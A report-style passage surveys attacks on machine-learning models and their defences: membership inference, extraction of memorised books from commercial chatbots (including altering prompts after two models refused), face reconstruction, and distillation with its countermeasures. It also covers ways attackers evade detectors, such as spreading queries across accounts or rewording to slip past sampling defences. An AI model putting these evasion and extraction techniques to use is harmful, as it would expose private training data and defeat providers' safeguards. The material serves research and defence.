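The attacker needs to know what scores to expect for members (records in the training data) and for non-members. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which attackers train themselves to behave like the target. The attacker trains each one on a random part of a dataset similar to the target's training data, and so knows which records it was trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs, and applies it to the target's outputs. This attack accounts for some classes being harder than others, but not for differences between records in the same class.

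The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues developed, makes a separate comparison for each record:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Take each model's score p for the record's true label and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that didn't.
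4. Query the target, convert its score in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1 for each of these pictures.

| Picture | Average if in training | Average if not | Target's score | Converted score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual bird | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
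| Ordinary car | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.998 | 6.2 | 1.06 |

The car picture has the higher score, but it would probably have had a similar score even if it was not in the training data. The bird picture's score is about six times as likely if the picture was in the training data as if it was not.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Carlini and colleagues set each attack to wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members. At that setting, LiRA found 8.4% of the members, the 2017 attack found 0.3%, and the fixed threshold found essentially none. LiRA can work with one query to the target per record, though also querying shifted or mirrored versions of the picture improves it. Most of the computation goes into the shadow models. The experiment used 256 of them, which took about six minutes each to train, or 26 hours in total, but the same models serve for every record. The attack worked just as well when the shadow models'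 training data had no overlap with the target's.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box attacks, because a record's final loss is the strongest single sign that it was in the training data.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that attackers can infer whether a picture was in the training data even when a service hides the loss by returning only labels. The attacker queries many slightly altered versions of the picture and counts how often the label stays correct. Training examples tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so their labels usually stay correct under more changes. The attack needs many queries per record, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could identify training examples with very few false alarms.

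### Why most accusations can be wrong

False alarms matter because members are often rare among the records an attacker wants to check. Suppose an attacker has a million candidate records, 1,000 of which were in the training data, and a test that detects 1% of members and wrongly flags 0.01% of non-members. The test flags ten members and about 100 of the 999,000 non-members, so only about 9% of the flagged records are members.

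In general, if a share π of the candidates are members,

share of accusations that are right = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 99% of the examples the same test flags would be members.

Lowering the false-positive rate can make an otherwise unreliable test useful. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found 2.2% of the members in the CIFAR-10 experiment. At those rates, testing the million candidates would flag 22 members and ten non-members, so 69% of those flagged would be members. Outside knowledge can also help. An insurer who already knows that someone attended the clinic behind a medical study starts with far fewer candidates.

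Average accuracy can hide a serious breach. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right only 50.05% of the time, but it completely exposes those 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

### The dispute over language models

Several papers reported that membership inference worked well on language models, with an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But these papers often used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, and the two groups differ in topics and style. In 2024, Das and colleagues showed that classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on several of these tests. The same year,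 Duan and colleagues compared members and non-members from the same source and found that the attacks often barely beat guessing.

Membership is also harder to define for text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may still share long passages with it, and that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching any training text.

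The attacks that Duan and colleagues doubted mostly used little compute and didn't train shadow models, so stronger attacks might have worked. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to a billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but when models made one pass through a typical amount of training text, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made members easier to find. Training a small model twice on half the text raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

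In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of single documents on a model that a developer had released. The Allen Institute for AI had published the training data, data order and intermediate versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion parameters. The researchers repeated the model's 50-billion-token mid-training stage but replaced about 0.2% of the text with new documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went in. The researchers could then compare their model with the institute's, which was nearly the same but had been trained without the new documents.

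In 4,832 of the pairs, one document appeared once in training, and the researchers had checked that neither document was in the earlier training data. Including a document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, and the included document's probability rose more than its partner's in 85% of pairs. An attacker's ability to detect this effect depended on what they could compare the model with.

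| Comparison | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 at best | not reported |
| Published version from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model retrained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The institute's matching run | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Small differences add up across documents, so a publisher with many texts is much more likely to detect training on its work than the author of a single text.

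When applied to single documents, the main test found only 3.8% of members (documents in the training data) at a false positive rate of 1%, even with the matching run, which no real attacker would have. If 0.2% of candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would not be in the training data. The test did better on short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where it found 52% of members with a threshold set specifically for those posts.

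Repetition had a large effect here too. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test found 6% of scientific papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four appearances and 79% at eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

A publisher testing whether a model was trained on its collection also needs comparable texts that the developer didn't use. Papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out became about 4% more probable per token, because the new training data contained many similar papers. This exceeded the 2% change from including a particular paper. Without comparable texts, a publisher could mistake training on the same subject for training on its own work.

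Most of these tests require the model's probability for each token of a chosen document. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with published weights, but most commercial APIs don't return them, and estimating them by repeated sampling could take a huge number of queries for a long document.

### Verifying memorised text

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, we can tell that the passage was in its training data without seeing the model's probabilities. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights store the text in some form, from extraction, where the model outputs it. A model may have memorised text that nobody has extracted.

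The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Researchers generally treat 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the shortest match that counts as evidence. If a model had never trained on a passage but still gave each correct token a probability of one half, which is high for most prose, it would get 50 in a row right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, but seven in a row, or roughly five words, once in 128.

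A long match between a model's output and a text doesn't show that the model trained on that text if the passage is a stock formula or the prompt contains the answer. For example, a chatbot can repeat a sentence the user gives it without having trained on it. Researchers can check for such errors by trying the method on a negative control, a text the model can't have trained on, such as a book published after its training ended. If the method appears to extract that book too, it is producing false positives.

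In an early demonstration published in 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then used membership inference to pick out passages it had probably memorised. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. They didn't know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they checked its output for exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

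Membership inference doesn't reliably predict which records can be extracted, because it can detect that a text was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 of which were. They could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

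### Extracting whole books

Popular books are easier to extract, probably because copies and quotations appear in many places in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) rebuilt a highly memorised book from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, starting from a single short prompt.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested four commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, which returned only text. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models refused until the researchers altered the prompts. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the cost of the requests to continue.

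| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure doesn't show how much it had memorised.

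Software joined matching passages separated by only a few words, then discarded any with fewer than 100 matching words. This scoring was strict enough that GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* scored zero despite having the right characters and events. As a negative control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and every model failed at the first step.

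Harry Potter is far from typical. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, yet most attempts extracted no more than 10% of the book. Extraction also failed at the first step for all four models on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel that was in a widely used collection of training texts. Failing to extract a book therefore doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

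*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three commercial and open models, fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full text, reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper objects that this measure counts any match of five or more words with any part of the book, and combines 100 answers for each excerpt, which is about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries were also half as long as the excerpts and could reveal some of the wording, and the paper had no negative control.

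Cooper co-wrote the rival study by Ahmed and colleagues, but the objection is sound. Five-word matches are common by chance, and many will occur in generated text 100 times the length of the book. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. The dispute is about how much of each book the models had memorised. Fine-tuning also requires more access than queries alone, because it changes the model.

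### Reconstructing faces

Membership inference starts with a record the attacker already has, whereas in model inversion the attacker searches for an input that the model strongly associates with a class. If each class in a face classifier is one person, the attacker can start with a blank image and keep adjusting its pixels to raise a chosen person's score. Fredrikson and colleagues showed that this can produce a recognisable face.

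An attacker who holds the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score, but one with black-box access has to find out by sending queries. Fredrikson and colleagues needed about 20,600 queries, or roughly two per pixel, to reconstruct one face from a classifier of 40 people's faces with 10,304 pixels per picture. Reconstructing all 40 would take about 800,000 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues found a way to reconstruct the faces with fewer queries. They used 41,216 queries to copy the classifier by equation solving, then ran the inversion on their copy. This reconstructed all 40 faces without further queries, and the faces looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model. At the speeds they assumed, the direct attack would have taken 16 hours, compared with ten hours of calculation and less than an hour of queries for the copy. For a single face, however, the direct attack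 would need only half as many queries as making the copy.

Inversion reveals less when a class covers many people or objects, because the result resembles the class as a whole rather than any particular training example. Tramèr and colleagues did recover individual examples from a kernel logistic regression, which stores training examples among its parameters. One model stored 20 handwritten digits, and solving for its parameters produced recognisable versions of them. Another stored 1,257, and when the attackers solved for only ten, they got images close to the average for each digit.

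### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an attacker learns. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, a membership test's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a test could find at most 0.027% of members. Among the million candidates, at most about 0.3% of those it flagged would be members, compared with 9% before. With ε = 8, the limit rises to 30% of members, which guarantees very little, although actual attacks may find far fewer.

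The definition rules out any useful training procedure without randomness. If a deterministic procedure produced one model from D and another from D′, the probability of getting the first model would be 1 for D and 0 for D′, which breaks the inequality for any δ below 1. So the procedure would have to produce the same model whenever two data sets differ by one record. Changing one record at a time can turn any data set into any other of the same size, so the model couldn't depend on what the records contain.

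The randomness that protects training data can all be added during training. A common method limits how much each example can change the weights in a training step, then adds random noise to the combined change. Carlini and colleagues describe private training of this general kind as the most widely deployed way to protect a neural network's training data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to stop code-completion models from memorising private code.

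Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the service can answer queries deterministically. The guarantee still holds after any number of queries, because the answers depend on the training records only through those weights. Repeating a query averaged away the noise in the lender's randomly reversed decisions, but it doesn't do so here, because training drew the noise once and built it into the model.

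Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time. If a passage appears in k records, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε, so a book copied across hundreds of websites gets much less protection than a private email that appears once. The noise it adds also tends to make the model less accurate, especially when ε is small.

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one training record, but it does not hide the model itself. Suppose the lender uses a differentially private procedure to set its income threshold from past loans. Removing one borrower's loan would barely change the probability of any particular threshold, so the threshold reveals little about that borrower. An applicant can still find the threshold in 17 queries and copy the model exactly, but the copy reveals no more about any past borrower than the original does.

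## Which defences raise the cost of extraction, and by how much?

Since differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying a model, operators need other defences for that. To evaluate each one, we need to know how much more an attacker has to spend, what honest users lose, and whether anyone has tested it against an attacker who knew about it.

The easiest defence is to return less detail. Withholding confidence scores made simple models 20 to 100 times as expensive to copy, but barely hindered the copying of BERT classifiers. Removing logit bias made a language model's width far more expensive to estimate. These figures already allow for adaptation, because the attackers knew what the interface withheld and chose their methods accordingly. Honest users also lose the confidence scores in the first case and control over token probabilities in the second. Neither change prevents distillation,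 which needs only the text that a chatbot has to return.

### Limits and prices

A limit on queries works best against attacks that need many. Ito and colleagues used 5.3 billion queries to recover a small network from its labels. At 10,000 queries a day, one account would take about 1,450 years to send them. The same limit wouldn't delay someone who needs 41 queries to copy a logistic regression.

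Distillation falls between these extremes, and attackers can easily divide the work among accounts. Anthropic alleged 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, which averages about 667 per account, or about seven a day if spread over three months. Some accounts probably sent far more, but a limit low enough to stop the average one would also stop many ordinary customers.

Charging per query prevents attackers from lowering their total bill by splitting queries across accounts, but raising the price increases honest customers' bills in the same proportion. Flat-rate subscriptions weaken this defence. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams.

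Providers can also make accounts harder to get. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies recommend stronger identity checks. If these checks added $20 to the cost of a fraudulent account, 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000 more. Honest customers would go through the checks once and give up some privacy.

### Looking for unusual queries

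Each step in the halving search for the lender's income threshold is half the size of the one before, which leaves a recognisable pattern that honest applications wouldn't produce. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2019, monitors the distribution of a user's successive queries and raises an alarm when it departs from normal use, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026). *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes a test of this kind, which checks whether the distances between pairs of queries follow the bell curve seen in honest traffic.

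*Fraternal Twins* (2017) proposed a detector for decision trees that watches for queries close to the tree's boundaries. The paper also tested an attacker who sent 40 harmless-looking cover queries for every real one. This multiplied the number of queries by 41, and the attacker still couldn't extract the whole tree. However, the attacker didn't know what the training data looked like, which made convincing cover queries hard to design. An attacker with a sample of that data could do better.

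Attacks on language models are harder to detect because attackers can send questions that people really ask. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a language model from the text it generates and tested ten defences, usually with 1,000 queries per attack. One attack, SeqKD, takes queries from a fixed pool and trains the copy directly on the model's answers. Another, QEDKS, starts with three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups.

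PRADA and two other detectors, MMD and SEAT, examined the queries in groups of 50. MMD and SEAT detected QEDKS's traffic, but SeqKD's mostly passed as ordinary. Real chatbot conversations from a public collection made up 80% of SeqKD's query pool, so a detector that used only the text had little evidence of an attack.

False alarms are a further problem. Liu and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds to flag roughly 5% of honest groups, then checked them on only four other honest groups, too few to measure the actual rate. The rate matters because, as with membership inference, the targets are rare. If 24,000 of a provider's ten million accounts were fraudulent, testing each account once at a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 499,000 honest accounts, and fewer than 5% of all flagged accounts would be fraudulent. For half of the flagged accounts to be fraudulent, the false-positive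 rate would have to be about 0.24%.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) studies this trade-off for detectors that remember earlier queries. It derives upper limits on how much such detectors can catch, although it considers attackers trying to fool a model rather than copy it.

*QUEEN* (2024) measures how sensitive each query is, keeps a running total, and starts altering the model's answers when the total gets too high. The paper reports that this stopped existing extraction attacks and worked better than earlier defences. But Diao and colleagues object that an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts so that each account looks harmless.

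Account behaviour may reveal extraction even when the queries don't. Help Net Security lists accounts that stay busy around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act in concert. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these signals. Some honest businesses also run automated jobs all night, and an attacker who knows the signals can slow down, though extraction then takes longer.

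The agencies also want providers to compare records, because a campaign spread across several companies may look small to each one. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has written that the government plans to share information about such campaigns with American AI companies.

### Queries that an observer can't recognise

Cryptography suggests that a better detector won't always help. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) considers someone who learns a function by querying it and wants to hide both the function and their intentions from an intermediary who sees every query and answer. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) defines the goal as ensuring that an efficient observer learns no more about the function than they could from random inputs and their outputs.

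Canetti and Karchmer's method assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The problem involves a secret list of bits and many random lists. For each random list, someone reports whether the number of positions where it and the secret both have a 1 is odd, but gets, say, 10% of the reports wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the secret if every report were right, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors. Cryptographers also assume that no efficient test can distinguish the reports from coin flips. An attacker can use this to make queries that look like random strings of bits but have a hidden relation between them, which the attacker uses to decode the answers.

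Under this assumption, the method can learn decision trees and parity functions, which check whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. Canetti and Karchmer point out that this exposes limitations of existing defences against extraction. Karchmer later proved that, if a stronger version of the assumption holds, no efficient defence that only observes queries can both leave honest users alone and stop every attacker from extracting a decision tree of moderate size.

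These results don't cover deep networks or language models. The disguised queries also look like random strings, which honest customers of a spam filter or chatbot rarely send, so a provider could reject them. A provider that can't recognise the queries may still recognise an attacker by payment details or timing. For language models, SeqKD's success with real users' questions is more relevant evidence than the theorems.

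Holmgren and Jawale study a learner who divides queries among k servers that all compute the same function. Their method can learn any function that is a weighted sum of a few parities, and k − 1 of the servers can't discover more by pooling their records than they could from random examples. Several cloud platforms may host the same commercial model, so sharing records among most of them might not be enough. As with covert learning, though, the proof covers much simpler functions than a language model.

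### Puzzles for suspicious users

If a provider suspects a user but isn't sure, it can require the user's computer to spend time solving a puzzle before each answer. In a typical proof-of-work puzzle, the server sends a string, and the user's computer has to find a number that, when hashed with the string, gives a result starting with a set number of zero bits. For 26 zero bits, this takes about 67 million attempts on average, but the server can check a solution with a single hash. *QUEEN* cites a 2022 paper on using these puzzles against extraction, *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*.

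At a million attempts per second, one puzzle takes about 67 seconds. For 16 million queries, this takes 298,000 hours of computing, which costs about $15,000 at an assumed price of five cents an hour. That wouldn't deter a well-funded company, and faster hardware would reduce the cost. The same puzzles would add about $5 million to the cost of an attack that needs 5.3 billion queries. If the detector wrongly suspected an honest user, that user would wait over a minute for each answer. An attacker who avoided suspicion would not have to solve any puzzles.

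### Answers that mislead a student

Operators can also change the answers so that a copy trained on them learns less. Orekondy and colleagues, who copied the bird classifier, later proposed prediction poisoning, which alters a classifier's scores to distort the copy's training as much as possible.

In the earlier example, the student scored a message 0.6 for fraud, 0.3 for advertising and 0.1 for ordinary mail, and training moved these scores towards the mail filter's. If the filter returned altered scores of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, the label would still be "fraud", but training would lower the student's fraud score and raise its score for ordinary mail.

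Altering the scores would not affect customers who use only the label, but those who use the scores to decide which messages to check by hand would make worse decisions. An attacker who knows the scores are altered can ignore them and train on the labels, and this version of the defence then works no better than withholding the scores.

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to text. As the model writes, the system favours tokens that would make a student model trained on them worse at chosen tasks. It doesn't have access to the attacker's student, so it estimates this effect using a stand-in model.

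Liu and colleagues tested this defence with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. The defence weakened the copy made by QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD or on SODA, an attack that trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Trace Rewriting, which rewrites the whole answer before the user sees it, reduced the copies' performance more consistently, but only modestly. These tests didn't include an attacker who rewrote or filtered the altered answers.

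The benchmark may also be a poor test of such defences, because its students gain little from copying. In a separate comparison using Llama models, the student trained with SeqKD scored 60.70% after 100 queries and 60.54% after 10,000. If more answers don't improve a student, spoiling those answers can't lower its score much. The results are therefore weak evidence about a campaign that collects millions of answers on a valuable skill.

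### Shared randomness between accounts

Antidistillation sampling changes the text that honest users receive. Diao and colleagues designed Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, or LADS, to avoid this. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and controls only the random draws that choose tokens. For each query, the system does the following:

1. It sorts the query into a bucket with others of similar meaning.
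2. It adds one to its count of this account's queries in that bucket.
3. It uses a secret key to turn the bucket number and the count into a seed.
4. It uses the seed to make the random draws for the answer.

Suppose the next token has probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The system draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if the number is below 0.705, the second if it is between 0.705 and 0.965, and the third otherwise. If an account's first algebra question produces a draw of 0.8, the system picks the second token. The account's next algebra question has a different seed and so a new draw, which means that someone with one account still gets answers with the usual probabilities and variety. But if 50 accounts each send the same algebra question as their first, all 50 get a draw of 0.8 and the same answer.

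In the simplest version, which has no prompts, 50 accounts that each make 20,000 queries collect only 20,000 different outputs between them, instead of a million. The theoretical limit on the error from having too little data is then about seven times (√50) as high. With prompts, the guarantee is strong only if the attacker's questions fall into far fewer buckets than the attacker has accounts.

For the language tests, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters answered ten versions of each problem from GSM8K and MATH, which cover mathematics, and HumanEval, which covers programming. To imitate imperfect sorting under LADS, versions in the same bucket shared a seed only 70% of the time.

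| Test and student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The students kept more than half of their gains in every test. (The paper's text gives smaller LADS gains on GSM8K than its results table.) For images, the result depended heavily on how much randomness the accounts shared. Diao and colleagues measured how far the student's images differed from real ones, with lower scores meaning a closer match. The student scored 8.5 without the defence, 29.8 when the accounts shared all their randomness and the sorting was at its best, and 9.2 when both settings were at 70%.

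The experiments didn't include an attacker who adapted to LADS. Diao and colleagues concede that someone could send similar questions from the same account, or reword them so that they land in different buckets, but consider it very difficult to work out the buckets. An attacker might not need to work them out, because sending all ten versions of a problem from one account would give each version in the same bucket its own seed. The 667 queries per account are enough for 66 such problems. LADS also has no effect on a collector who never asks about the same thing twice, or on a service that runs at temperature zero and makes no random draws.

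Honest users with one account lose nothing. A research group that tests a model through many accounts would see less variety than it should, so Diao and colleagues recommend offering such groups separate access.

### Altered answers for suspects

The US agencies' September 2026 advisory recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that the options include showing less reasoning, varying the style, and reaching correct answers by different routes. Providers can also switch a suspect to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies also suggest adding noise to the outputs, although attackers can average away noise that changes with every query.

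A wrongly suspected user would pay for one model and get another, with no way of knowing and so no reason to complain. In the example with ten million accounts, this could happen to 499,000 honest customers. Showing them less reasoning does less harm than giving them a weaker model, which may get the answer wrong.

The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. This would help evaluators the provider knows about, but not a hospital or software company that runs its own tests before relying on the model. A false accusation of extraction could lead such a customer to reject a good model or build its product around a weaker one.

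Attackers may notice the changes before honest users do. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already look for countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect. A change therefore has to pass those checks and still spoil the training data. The agencies' summary of their advice includes no estimate of how much any of these measures would reduce a student model's ability.

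### Watermarks that survive copying

A watermark gives the owner evidence for a later claim of theft, but it doesn't make the model harder to copy. The owner of an image classifier can create secret trigger images, for example by blending pictures from two classes, and train the model to give them a label that other models wouldn't. If a suspect model gives the same labels, it may be a copy.

Copying often removes the watermark, a weakness that *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, also reports. An attacker who sends ordinary pictures never sees the triggers, and the target may process triggers with neurons that ordinary pictures barely use. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, address this by rehearsing the theft during training:

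1. Train the target on ordinary and trigger images, and a simulated copy on ordinary images only.
2. Update the copy slightly so that its scores on ordinary images move closer to the target's.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the trigger images, L_WM, which is low if the copy has picked up the watermark.
4. Calculate how changing the target's weights would have changed the copy's training, and through it this loss. Adjust the target's weights θ accordingly, then return to step 2.

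The adjustment is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_WM/∂θ + α ∂L_U/∂θ)

where L_U is the target's loss on ordinary images, μ sets the size of the step, and α sets how much accuracy counts relative to the watermark.

On small colour images, one pass of this training sharply increased how often copies made with Knockoff Nets gave the trigger labels. The target's accuracy fell slightly and then recovered. Mei and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the watermark but not its form, and that the attacker may compress the copy or copy it again to remove the watermark. They don't consider an attacker who knows how the owner made the triggers.

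Watermarks for language models usually alter word choice. In one common design, a secret key and the previous few tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the system adds 2 to the logits of those tokens. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, selecting only the second token would raise its probability from 26% to 72%. Someone with the key can count the selected tokens in a text. Unmarked text would have about 250 per 1,000 tokens, and 300 would be very unlikely by chance. A student model trained on marked text may produce slightly more of these tokens than expected, which the owner can test for.

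Liu and colleagues tested this design, calling it Radioactivity, on SeqKD students. They also tested attackers who rewrote the marked answers before training, either with paraphrasing software or by translating them into French and back. The table shows the students' accuracy and a score for how closely their answers resembled the teacher's.

| Student's training text | Accuracy | Similarity to teacher |
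|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answers | 58.29% | 0.374 |
| Marked answers | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated twice | 48.62% | 0.088 |

Paraphrasing and translation both weakened the watermark in the student, and translation brought it closer to the level in an unmarked model. Translation reduced accuracy by over nine points, but paraphrasing reduced it by only two. The loss of similarity to the teacher's wording would matter little to an attacker who only wants its skills.

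Two other text watermarks left no clear signal in students trained with SeqKD, even without rewriting. With other attacks, Radioactivity's signal was sometimes weaker in students trained on watermarked text than in those trained on unwatermarked text. A student trained on far more than 1,000 answers might retain a clearer signal.

An owner without a watermark can compare a suspect model's answers with the original's. DuFFin, which Liu and colleagues also tested, does this with 508 multiple-choice questions. It didn't consistently rate three copies as closer to the original than four unrelated models were, because unrelated models can also agree on many answers. An owner who relied on it could accuse a developer who had copied nothing.

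## What threat model does query-only access imply?

Defences against extraction work only if the attacker must go through the operator to reach the model. Query limits, puzzles and altered answers have no effect on someone who has their own copy of the weights. "Black-box" is therefore an assumption about the attacker, and an operator who relies on it has to check that it holds.

### What the weights add

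Someone with the weights can compute gradients. A gradient lists how much an output, such as a confidence score, would change after a small change to each input. For a picture with 784 pixels, they can get all 784 values in one calculation, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. A black-box attacker who receives exact scores can estimate these values by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 785 queries. This is far harder with labels alone. Ito and colleagues needed about 265,000 queries for each bend in the decision boundary.

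A white-box attacker can read the model's internal states (the numbers each layer passes to the next) and retrain the model for a new purpose. They can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and the operator has no log of them. A black-box attacker pays for each query, leaves a record and may lose the account. The operator may also replace the model during the attack, leaving the attacker with answers from two different systems.

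An operator can cut off a user's queries by closing their account, but can't recall a leaked model file. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law protects models as trade secrets, and argue that owners lose this protection once a model leaks. An owner may still be able to sue whoever leaked the model, but a lawsuit doesn't remove the copies.

A thief who has the weights of a trillion-parameter model still needs expensive hardware to run it, because at 16 bits per parameter the weights fill two terabytes, far more than one GPU can hold. The weights file also doesn't include the training data, or the hidden prompts and filters used with the model in a product.

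### From labels to full weights

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe de facto white-box access, an arrangement between the two extremes. The user can indirectly run any procedure on the model, including gradient calculations and retraining, but can't copy the weights. They class access to token probabilities as "grey-box", but in this report it counts as black-box because the user still only sends inputs and sees outputs.

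The table combines these levels with the attacks from earlier sections.

| Access | What it allows | What stays hidden | What the defender can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Finding decision boundaries, training a surrogate, recovering the weights of simple or very small models | Scores, and in practice the weights of large networks | Price, limit and log queries, close accounts, change the model |
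| Labels and scores | Solving for a logistic regression's weights, stronger membership inference | Internal states, and in practice the weights of large networks | All of the above, and round or withhold scores |
| Generated text | Distilling skills, extracting some memorised text, roughly estimating size | Exact token probabilities, weights | Price, limit and log queries, alter or watermark answers |
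| Text with log-probabilities and logit bias | Finding the width and most of the last layer | Most of the earlier layers | Remove either option |
| Supervised remote access to internals | Gradients, inspection and retraining | A usable copy of the weights | Approve and log each experiment, end the session |
| Full weights | All of this locally, without limits or logs | Training data and code, unless these leak too | Take legal action, protect later versions |

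### Attacks that transfer from a copy

An evader may not need the target's gradients if a surrogate's gradients point in a similar direction. The earlier regression labels an input positive when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. Suppose an attacker has a poor surrogate, x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5, whose weights have the right signs but the wrong sizes. Both models label the input (0.2, 0.3) positive. From the surrogate's weights, the attacker can tell that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ should reduce the total. Changing each by 0.3 gives (−0.1, 0.6), which lowers the target's total from 0.6 to −0.3 and changes the label in both models. Researchers say that such an attack transfers.

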